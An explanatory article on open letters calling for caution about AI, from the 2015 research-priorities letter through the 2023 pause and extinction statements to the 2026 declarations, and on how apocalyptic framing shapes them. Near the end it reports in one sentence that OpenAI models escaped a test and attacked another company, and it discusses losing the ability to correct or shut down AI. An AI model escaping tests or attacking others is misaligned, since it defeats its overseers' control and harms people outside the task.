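# Open letters on AI and the use of apocalyptic framing in campaigns for caution

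## What are the open letters, and what makes a warning apocalyptic?

Since 2015, AI researchers, company leaders and campaign groups have published open letters asking governments and laboratories to regulate, slow or stop the development of powerful AI. An open letter is a public text addressed to companies, governments or everyone, and its influence depends partly on who signs it. Short ones are often called statements. Some of the letters on AI warn of human extinction, and people have argued about that choice as much as about the letters' requests.

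The letters mostly concern two kinds of system. One is frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies that build these models are called frontier labs. Frontier AI is hard to define in law because the term covers different models as the technology improves. In 2025, California's legislators based their definition on the amount of computing used in training. Under their law, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

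Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Leading AI companies openly aim to build it, as a signatory of a 2025 statement against superintelligence noted in Asia Times.

### What the signatures add

An open letter contains a claim, a request, and a list of people who endorse both. *Should Philosophers Sign Petitions or Open Letters?* (The Faculty Lounge, 2019) summarises a New York Times essay in which the philosopher Agnes Callard identified the list as the distinguishing feature. The names are meant to persuade readers beyond whatever argument the text contains. Callard disliked this because, although people can learn from one expert, a large group of them is "about as conducive to conversation as a firing squad", in a passage reprinted by the blog UO Matters (2019). A reader of the blog replied that people sign to draw attention to an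 argument, and that Callard had misunderstood this.

Most people who read a letter about AI cannot check its technical claims, so they have good reason to care who signed it. But a signature is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, judging by the interviews in *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) with early signatories of that year's letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 of the signatories. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. They all believed that AI development was going too fast, and they wanted developers, regulators and the public to notice.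 The sample is tiny and self-selected, as the two interviewers admit, so it cannot show what the letter's 50,000 other signatories thought. It does show that people can sign a letter while holding a much weaker view than the one it states.

Signatories also influence one another. In *Harper's Letter*, an essay about a different controversy, al-Gharbi (2020) observed that each respected name makes the next person more confident about signing without much thought. According to Times Higher Education's *Are open letters an appropriate channel for scientific debate?*, the Stanford professor John Ioannidis complained during the Covid pandemic that scientists' petitions created a "false sense of certainty" and that signatories might lack expertise in key parts of the question.

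Organisers can reduce these weaknesses. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind a 2023 statement on extinction, confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the pause letter, recruited across political lines for its 2025 statement on superintelligence. The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security advisor. People who agree on little else are less likely to be copying each other, though most of them are not experts on AI.

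A list of signatures can't show how many people declined to sign, which takes a survey to measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. That is a striking number of worried specialists, but most respondents did not go that high, and a signature list doesn't show that majority.

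### Framing

The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard definition of framing in *Framing* (1993). To frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient (noticeable, meaningful or memorable to the audience) in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. Entman's example was American news during the cold war. Reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels' atheistic aggression, and presented American support for the other side as the solution.

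The facts a writer omits matter as much as those included. Entman illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it over a gamble. When it was described as "400 people will die", 22% did. Both wordings describe the same outcome, but each omits either the deaths or the survivors.

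Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influences anyone, because readers bring their own ideas to it.

Much of the framing in the AI debate concerns whether to slow down or speed up. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They found this question at the centre of the moral debate, and found separate disputes over how AI gets built and whether it is a tool or something more like a mind.

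### What makes a frame apocalyptic

Apocalyptic framing means presenting AI mainly as a threat of human extinction or irreversible collapse that calls for exceptional action soon. This definition combines the scale of the harm, its irreversibility and the urgency of the remedy, and a text can include one of these without the others.

Much alarming language about AI describes harms too small to count as apocalyptic. Under the California law, a risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An incident at that threshold would be terrible, but many orders of magnitude smaller than extinction.

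Irreversibility is central to existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition in *Existential Risk* covers both the early end of intelligent life and the lasting destruction of its potential. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) documents authors in the AI debate who use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. It proposes keeping "existential" mainly for extinction, since most people in the debate use it that way. This narrower usage is tidier, but it would leave out permanent collapse and newer scenarios in which nobody dies suddenly. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, discusses and criticises accounts of "gradual disempowerment", where people hand over the economy, culture and government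 to AI piece by piece until they cannot take them back. A letter built on such a scenario could be apocalyptic in scale and irreversibility without describing a moment of disaster.

The study of international security offers a useful parallel for urgency. In 1998 Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the name "securitization" to speech that presents something as an immediate, existential threat and so makes emergency measures legitimate. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives a short account. The term describes what speakers do, and using it does not settle whether the threat is real.

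Because the definition includes the word "mainly", a ten-paragraph letter about misinformation and jobs with one sentence on extinction does not qualify as apocalyptic, although newspapers may well quote only that sentence.

### One warning, three versions

A made-up example shows how the definition works. Take the worry that people may lose control of advanced AI, meaning that they could no longer correct it or shut it down. A campaigner might write any of these:

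- *Extinction.* "Companies are racing to build machines they cannot control. If they succeed, everyone may die, and there will be no second try. Governments must stop them now."
- *Safety engineering.* "Developers cannot yet verify that an advanced model will accept correction. No lab should train past an agreed limit until its monitoring meets a tested standard."
- *Jobs and children.* "Companies are handing our work, and our children's conversations, to systems nobody can reliably oversee. Families and workers should decide how far this goes."

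| Version | Problem | Cause | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | Everyone could die | A reckless race | Governments halt the work |
| Safety engineering | Nobody can verify the model's behaviour | Immature methods | Limits tied to tests |
| Jobs and children | Families and workers lose their say | Companies replacing people | Public control over use |

Only the extinction version has all three apocalyptic features, but the safety-engineering version could lead to an equally strict policy. If no lab can meet the standard, no lab may train past the limit, which amounts to a halt. How dramatic a warning is doesn't determine how strict its request is, so objecting to the framing is different from objecting to the request.

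Unlike Kahneman and Tversky's two descriptions, these three versions are not logically equivalent. An AI system could put millions out of work while obeying its owners perfectly, so the third version, about jobs and children, could describe a real harm that involves hardly any loss of control. A campaigner who moves from the first version to the third changes the emphasis and, to some extent, the subject.

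All three have real counterparts. The 2023 statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits based on measurements of their models, and cross each limit only once their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. The chief science officer of Anthropic, a rival lab, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which mostly discusses whether one of the measurements is a good yardstick. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters includes the Pro-Human AI Declaration, from March 2026, with a summary about companies replacing humans "in ever more roles" and about dignity and liberty.

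### Truth, framing and motive

Arguments about the letters often confuse three questions: whether the claim is true, how its authors framed it, and why they made it. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), detractors of the 2023 letters accused prominent signatories of trying to shut out competitors for financial gain, or of ignoring humanitarian and environmental harms already under way. The first accusation concerns motive and the second concerns framing. AI could still be dangerous even if both are right. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes one speaker who attributed the talk of existential risk to male status anxiety and another who compared it to a new religion. The second speaker also argued that believers cannot explain how the disaster would happen, an objection to the claim itself that deserves an answer on its merits.

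Motive would be irrelevant if a letter contained a complete argument that readers could check, but a one-sentence statement with hundreds of names contains almost no argument. Readers have to take the signatories' word for it, so it is sensible to ask what the signatories stand to gain. A financial interest lowers the weight of a signature but does not show that the claim is false. Likewise, a signatory with nothing to gain can be sincere and still mistaken.

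### Two precedents

Scientists had used the form for dangerous technology long before AI. Two earlier letters, each with eleven signatories, show how differently it can work.

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955), a text on nuclear war that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before dying. It warned of "universal death", and its warning has every feature of the apocalyptic frame. It distinguished scale from irreversibility: the world might recover within a few centuries if everyone in London, New York and Moscow died, but a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It relied on expert opinion, reporting that "the men who know most are the most gloomy", while conceding that none of these experts called the worst outcome certain. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* argued that a ban on nuclear weapons alone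 would not last, since both sides would start making bombs again as soon as war broke out. It therefore urged governments to acknowledge that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle all disputes peacefully. Two signatories, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Hermann Muller, attached reservations in footnotes, a practice that might have improved later open letters.

The Manifesto led to a meeting, though governments did not renounce war. Russell had sought signatories acceptable on both sides of the Iron Curtain, and in 1957, after two years of organisational and political trouble, 22 participants met at Pugwash in Nova Scotia, including seven Americans and three Soviets. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, an account based on Russell's archive, credits the Pugwash conferences that followed with a crucial role in negotiating the 1963 treaty against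 nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Press release* (1995) announced a Peace Prize shared between the conferences and Joseph Rotblat, who had also signed the Manifesto. Any credit for the treaty belongs more to the years of private contact between scientists that the letter started than to the letter's effect on its readers.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), a letter by the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, had a much narrower subject. Biologists had just learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, including a species that lives in the human gut. Berg and his colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment: those that might give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and those that linked DNA from animal viruses to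 DNA able to copy itself. They also asked the head of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to consider setting up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They said that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile work. They made the request urgently but did not mention extinction, though Time headlined its own account of the affair *Doomsday*.

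Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. About 150 of them met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume research under strict rules. The NIH issued guidelines in July 1976. None of the proposed laws passed.

This was easier than anything Russell had attempted, for several reasons. The signatories were asking their own profession to stop, and the halt would restrict their own work. They included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose cloning work in 1973 had set off the concern. The halt covered named experiments and came with a way to end it. The NIH paid for most of the research, so it could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. Within a few years researchers concluded that the dangers were minimal,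 as many of them had expected, and the NIH could relax its rules because the guidelines already provided for amendment.

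## What did the letters of 2015 to 2023 say, and who signed them?

The open letters on AI began in a much milder tone than Russell's or Berg's. In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, and on 11 January it published a letter calling for more research on safety. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge reported in its announcement, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), that more than 70 researchers had already signed, including all three co-founders of Google's AI lab DeepMind.

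The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is mostly about opportunity. Its signatories expected AI's influence on society to grow and thought that an end to disease and poverty was "not unfathomable". They wanted researchers to work out how to gain these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", but the letter names no pitfalls and leaves the details to an attached document about research topics. The letter's closest thing to a warning is the sentence "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The signatories did not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down.

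Almost anyone in the field could accept this, and more than 11,000 people eventually signed. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of neural networks who split over the extinction statement eight years later. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, signed, and so did Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who later predicted that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Because all of these people could sign the letter, their signatures reveal little about how dangerous any of them thought AI was. The letter did attract money from Elon Musk, another signatory, who announced $10 million for research grants four days later, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

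The Future of Life Institute's next letter, the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), was announced at an AI conference on 28 July. It concerned weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that hunts people matching a description. It did not cover cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, because humans choose their targets. The signatories argued that autonomous weapons were only years away and that if any major military power developed them, an arms race was almost inevitable. They warned that because these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials, they would become cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

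The harms described in this letter are assassination, repression and ethnic massacre. These fall short of extinction, so the letter is alarming but not apocalyptic. The signatories conceded that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce casualties for the army that owns them, but argued that this would make it easier to go to war. They also acknowledged a professional interest, since they feared that AI weapons would provoke a public backlash against their whole field.

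By January 2016, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed the letter, according to Stop Killer Robots. Like Berg and his colleagues, the researchers proposed limits on their own field. But the letter claims that most AI researchers had no interest in building weapons, in which case the ban would not have kept most of them from work they wanted to do.

### The pause letter

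In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable version yet of the model behind ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and published a week later, responded to models of this kind. The letter is just under 600 words long and opens by accusing AI labs of being in "an out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could understand or reliably control.

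The signatories then asked four rhetorical questions: whether we should let machines fill our information channels with propaganda, whether we should automate every job, "including the fulfilling ones", whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. The first harm was one that most readers would have recognised in 2023, while the last was still theoretical. The letter has no argument connecting the questions, and the signatories presumably wanted readers who answered no to the first to answer no to the rest.

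The letter never uses "extinction". The closest phrase is "replace us", which could mean anything from mass unemployment to death. "Catastrophic" occurs once, in a sentence about other technologies that society has halted, and a footnote lists human cloning and eugenics among the examples. The letter has apocalyptic passages, but it gives as much space to propaganda and jobs.

The letter's references are just as mixed. They include Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the paper, objected that the letter misused it. Her concerns were concentrated power, oppression and damage to the information ecosystem, and had "never been about 'too powerful AI'", according to VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*.

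The signatories of "Pause Giant AI Experiments" (2023) asked every AI lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 at once, for six months or longer. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", but apart from its minimum length, most of the terms were vague. If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter justified the timing by quoting OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. The signatories replied, "We agree. That point is now."

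During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a very demanding standard of proof used in criminal trials. The supporting footnote mentions "ample legal precedent" but cites a principle from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI systems must not pose "unreasonable safety risk". A system could easily meet that standard and still fail the letter's.

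The signatories also wanted developers to help governments set up new regulators, a system for tracking large concentrations of computing power, watermarks for AI-made content, audits, legal liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Six months was too short for all this, as the Future of Life Institute agreed in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its answers to critics, published on 31 March. The institute hoped that the pause would give competing companies time to coordinate and would build political will for the rest.

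The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4", but the institute suggested in its FAQ a limit on the computation used in training. It said that products already on the market could stay there and that most AI research could continue. It was also deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and other existing harms, it said. It believed the labs themselves would like a pause but felt unable to stop while their competitors carried on.

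The institute's answer on whether other countries would catch up is less convincing. It replied that six months was too short for that. But if a pause is too short to change anyone's position in the race or to build the new institutions, a lot depends on what happens when it ends. The letter requires only that developers be confident of positive effects and manageable risks before building powerful systems. The FAQ cites the recombinant DNA moratorium as a precedent, but that moratorium came with a plan for ending it.

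### Real and false signatures

Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and with the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when it was published. They included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, Fortune (2023) reported. Some staff of Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed, but nobody from OpenAI did, according to VICE. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause when a podcast interviewer asked him about the letter that week, Mollman (2023) reported.

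Some of the signatures were fake. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates both appeared on an early version, Altman near the top. Anthony Aguirre, a member of the institute's board, confirmed to Gorrell, in *Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that both signatures were fake and that the institute had tightened its vetting. Altman's name then reappeared, along with the rapper Ja Rule's. VICE also found impersonators of LeCun and of China's president, Xi Jinping. The institute blamed people who had shared the letter on social media before its official release, which let others maliciously add names. It stopped displaying new signatures until it could check them.

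The prank signatures damaged the letter because so many readers were relying on the names. People working in AI told Gorrell that they "didn't trust any of it". Some genuine signatories weakened it further. Mostaque, for example, wrote on Twitter that a six-month pause was probably not the best idea.

The total is uncertain too. The institute's page shows 31,810 signatures, while Struckman and Kupiec counted more than 50,000 within two months. The larger figure may include names that the institute had collected but not verified.

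### Why early signatories signed

Struckman and Kupiec did their interview study for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where they were students. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and, hoping for more replies, added nearly every early signatory from MIT. Those who answered, by interview or questionnaire, included professors, company heads and retired academics on five continents.

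Like Vardi, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, disliked the text. He thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read all of it. The signatories had different audiences in mind. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious", since a firm that slows down alone may lose business. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was thinking of governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Others hoped to correct the public's understanding of AI, or valued the letter as a statement by people in the industry that AI is too important to leave to the market.

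Their worries were mostly about systems that already existed, and Vardi said, "Doomsday is not upon us." They described developers releasing models without being able to explain how they work, which Winfield called "bad engineering". They expected more convincing misinformation, phishing and voice-cloning fraud. Several had noticed how easily people become attached to chatbots. Most mentioned job losses, many were troubled by the growing power of a few companies, and some objected to the low pay and traumatic work of content moderators and data labelers.

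A few signatories did share the fear of extinction. The programmer James Koppel argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build it. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, was less certain but thought there might be "only one shot at getting something right".

Some of the less apocalyptic signatories still considered strict regulation. Vardi and Phillip Isola, an MIT professor worried mainly about military uses, both raised the possibility of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

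The sample is small and over-represents MIT. The interviews took place in spring 2023, after weeks of criticism of the letter, so some signatories may have described themselves as more sceptical than they had been when they signed. Still, they were among the experts whose names gave the letter its credibility.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky refused to sign for the opposite reason. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that the letter understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it", although he thought a six-month halt was better than none.

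He argued that the important threshold was AI smarter than humans, not the "human-competitive" AI the letter discussed. Nobody could calculate in advance where that threshold lay, he wrote, so a lab might cross it without noticing. He expected that if someone built such an AI under anything like present conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die", because developers do not know how to make an AI care about people, and an AI that didn't care would use the matter they are made of for something else. The field had taken more than 60 years to reach the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe might take half that long. He also argued that researchers could not learn from a first failure, as engineers usually do, because nobody would survive it.

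He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and set a limit on training computation, lowering it as algorithms became more efficient. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

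Some critics took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky explained in a later note that he meant conventional attacks, to be carried out even if the target country threatened nuclear retaliation. He conceded that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them and that his proposal was extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

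Yudkowsky's article is fully apocalyptic, and its demands are at least consistent with its premise. A six-month pause is a reasonable start if the labs are merely moving too fast, but it makes little sense if the likely outcome is the death of everyone. Yudkowsky and most of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed therefore disagreed more about the size of the danger than about tactics.

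### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which was much shorter and much more direct than the pause letter. In a single sentence of 22 words, the signatories urged the world to treat the danger of extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks", and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

According to a short preamble, experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many took those risks seriously. Each worried expert would learn that others were worried, and would know that the others had learned it too. In an interview quoted in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had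 previously expressed such fears only in private. The organisers first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely. It then spread to the labs.

More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, and the number later passed 500, according to TIME. The May signatories included Altman and Gates, whose names pranksters had forged in March, as well as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Neither LeCun nor any other leader at Meta had signed, as the center's press release noted. Musk and Wozniak were missing too. Hinton and Bengio headed a long list of academics, which included professors at Chinese universities and specialists in nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate.

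The environmentalist Bill McKibben also signed, despite the risk of drawing attention away from global warming. According to Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, McKibben explained that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier, and that he hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, so someone who thought extinction very unlikely could sign it if they thought the chance worth reducing. Lila Ibrahim, who signed as Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, later told Fortune (2026) that the risk was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be guesswork. The word "alongside" is also cautious, because it puts AI on a list of global priorities without claiming that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's press release had a bolder headline, "Risk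 of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The release also called it "crucial" to address the harms that AI was already causing, which the signed sentence did not mention.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Just under 600 words | 22 words |
| Stated harm | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control | Extinction |
| Request | A halt of at least six months in training models beyond GPT-4, by government order if necessary, and a list of new rules | That reducing the risk become a "global priority" |
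| Who would have to act | All labs able to train such models, then governments | Nobody in particular |
| Signatures at launch | Over 1,100 | Over 350 |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None signed | All three signed |

The text with the more frightening claim contained the weaker request. Its claim is apocalyptic in scale and irreversibility but only implies urgency.

### Why the lab heads signed in May and not in March

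The pause would have stopped these companies from training their next models, while the extinction statement didn't commit them to anything. That difference might be enough to explain the two lists of signatories, but Altman and Hassabis gave more specific reasons.

Altman said at an MIT event in April that he agreed with parts of the pause letter but that it "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Business Insider. Dixit (2023), in *'Lacked technical nuance'*, reported that he also denied a claim in an earlier version of the letter that OpenAI was training GPT-5. Altman had a point about nuance, since the letter did not say how to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4, but Meyer observed that a 22-word statement is hardly more nuanced.

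Hassabis objected to the pause itself. In a book chapter excerpted by the LessWrong user williamkiely, he asked who besides the signatories would stop, how anyone would get China to join, and who would monitor compliance. He added that a pause could make things worse because chips would keep improving. After a ten-year moratorium, for example, a teenager's home computer might have the power of a data centre. The pause letter partly addresses his objections by calling for verification and the participation of every key actor, but it has no plan for achieving either. The moratorium in his example is also twenty times longer than the letter's minimum. Yudkowsky shared some of these doubts about a short, voluntary pause, and concluded that governments should enforce an indefinite, worldwide one.

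The explanation may be simpler for Hinton. According to Meyer, he was still a Google employee in March and avoided criticizing any company while he worked there.

Meyer wrote that the lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw" for the executives, because the sentence made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do with it. Hendrycks said that the center had left out policy on purpose, to unite experts who disagreed about remedies. He told Fortune that longer texts lose their main message and that "people might object to small details". The organisers therefore had their own reason for brevity, though the executives may also have found it convenient.

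The signatures fit either motive, since an executive who sincerely feared extinction and one who only wanted to seem important would both have found the statement easier to sign than the pause letter. One person could also have both motives. None of the labs paused, and Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the March letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected them to. Roose reported that Altman did endorse one concrete rule that spring, a government licence for companies building the largest models. OpenAI would have needed such a licence too, though a rich company could meet its conditions more easily than a new competitor.

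## How did the wording of the appeals change in 2025 and 2026?

The Future of Life Institute published its next big appeal on 22 October 2025, two and a half years after the pause letter. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would do the work "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supported it. The new statement applied only to superintelligence, which nobody had built yet, and had no fixed end date, whereas the pause letter had covered every model more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

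The reasons for the prohibition are in a paragraph of context above the signed sentence, not in the sentence itself. The paragraph lists economic obsolescence, the loss of freedom, dignity and control, and risks to national security, and it ends with "even potential human extinction", which was the only harm in the 2023 statement. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints the paragraph in full.

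The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Stuart Russell, quoted in Hardin's press release, said the statement was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the statement's first condition, but "prohibition" is an odd word for a safety standard, and AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) took the word literally.

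More than 700 people had signed at launch, according to AFP. Mowshowitz soon counted 32,214, and the AI Safety Newsletter later reported over 50,000 and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, two evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI, Prince Harry, the musician will.i.am and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The signatories Hardin names include no head of a frontier lab.

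Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, called the statement counterproductive. According to Mowshowitz, Ball argued that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it would take a global body with dangerous powers. Ball also didn't see how research into safe superintelligence could continue if nobody could develop superintelligence until it was proven safe. He would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply said "never". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed that the drafters had added the conditions to win over people like Ball.

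Ball's critics thought the details could wait. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can establish that they care about something before working out a plan. Max Tegmark pointed out that campaigners had called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour is much easier to regulate, which seems right. One country can ban child labour on its own, but a ban on superintelligence fails if a single capable country stays out. A reader of Mowshowitz's blog asked whether any technology had ever met the two conditions. If none has, the prohibition might be permanent in practice.

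In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already published a much blunter text, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title states the book's argument, where "it" means superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding. Mowshowitz largely agreed, but he added "probably" when he explained the title as meaning that everyone on the planet would die. Soares signed the October statement even though he would have written it differently, because he didn't want to quarrel over small differences.

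### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The next appeal, a declaration of 33 principles, kept the prohibition but changed nearly everything else. According to Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, a coalition of unions, faith groups, parents' groups and campaigners from left and right ratified the declaration in New Orleans, and the Future of Life Institute released it on 4 March 2026. The organisations behind it included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

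*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opens by describing a "race to replace" people, first as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions" and then in most jobs and decisions. It does not use the word "extinction". Many of its principles concern products that people already use. Companies would have to test chatbots before release for their effect on suicidal thoughts, label AI-made content and avoid making their products addictive. Executives could go to prison if their systems caused catastrophic harm.

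One of these principles bans the development of superintelligence, with the same two conditions as in October and almost the same wording. Another forbids AI systems that can "autonomously self-improve". This is at least as strict as anything in the pause letter, but a teacher or pastor who signed out of concern about chatbots and children might barely have noticed it.

The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, gave qualified support. It attached a statement that supported "the spirit" of the principles and listed eight policies of its own, on bargaining rights, copyright, training and similar matters. None of the eight concerns superintelligence. The statement also warned against treating AI adoption as inevitable and stressed the technology's limitations. The list of backers therefore included both people who doubt that AI can replace a skilled worker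 and Yoshua Bengio, who fears that it could surpass all humans.

By late 2026 the declaration's website listed 908 people and 313 organisations. The people included Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, whose work the prohibition could restrict.

### From "pause" to "pacing"

Frontier labs had meanwhile begun using AI to do AI research. Progress could speed up sharply through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026). On 28 July, a week after news that OpenAI models had escaped a test and attacked another company, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs published a statement that also used the word "option" but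 not the word "pause".

Pacing the Frontier (2026), as the statement is called, is two short paragraphs and a request. The signatories reason as follows:

1. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.
2. Nobody can predict how much this will speed up progress, but capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems.
3. Society may therefore need to buy time for security measures and oversight.
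4. Competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.
5. The tools for slowing everyone together do not exist.

They ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

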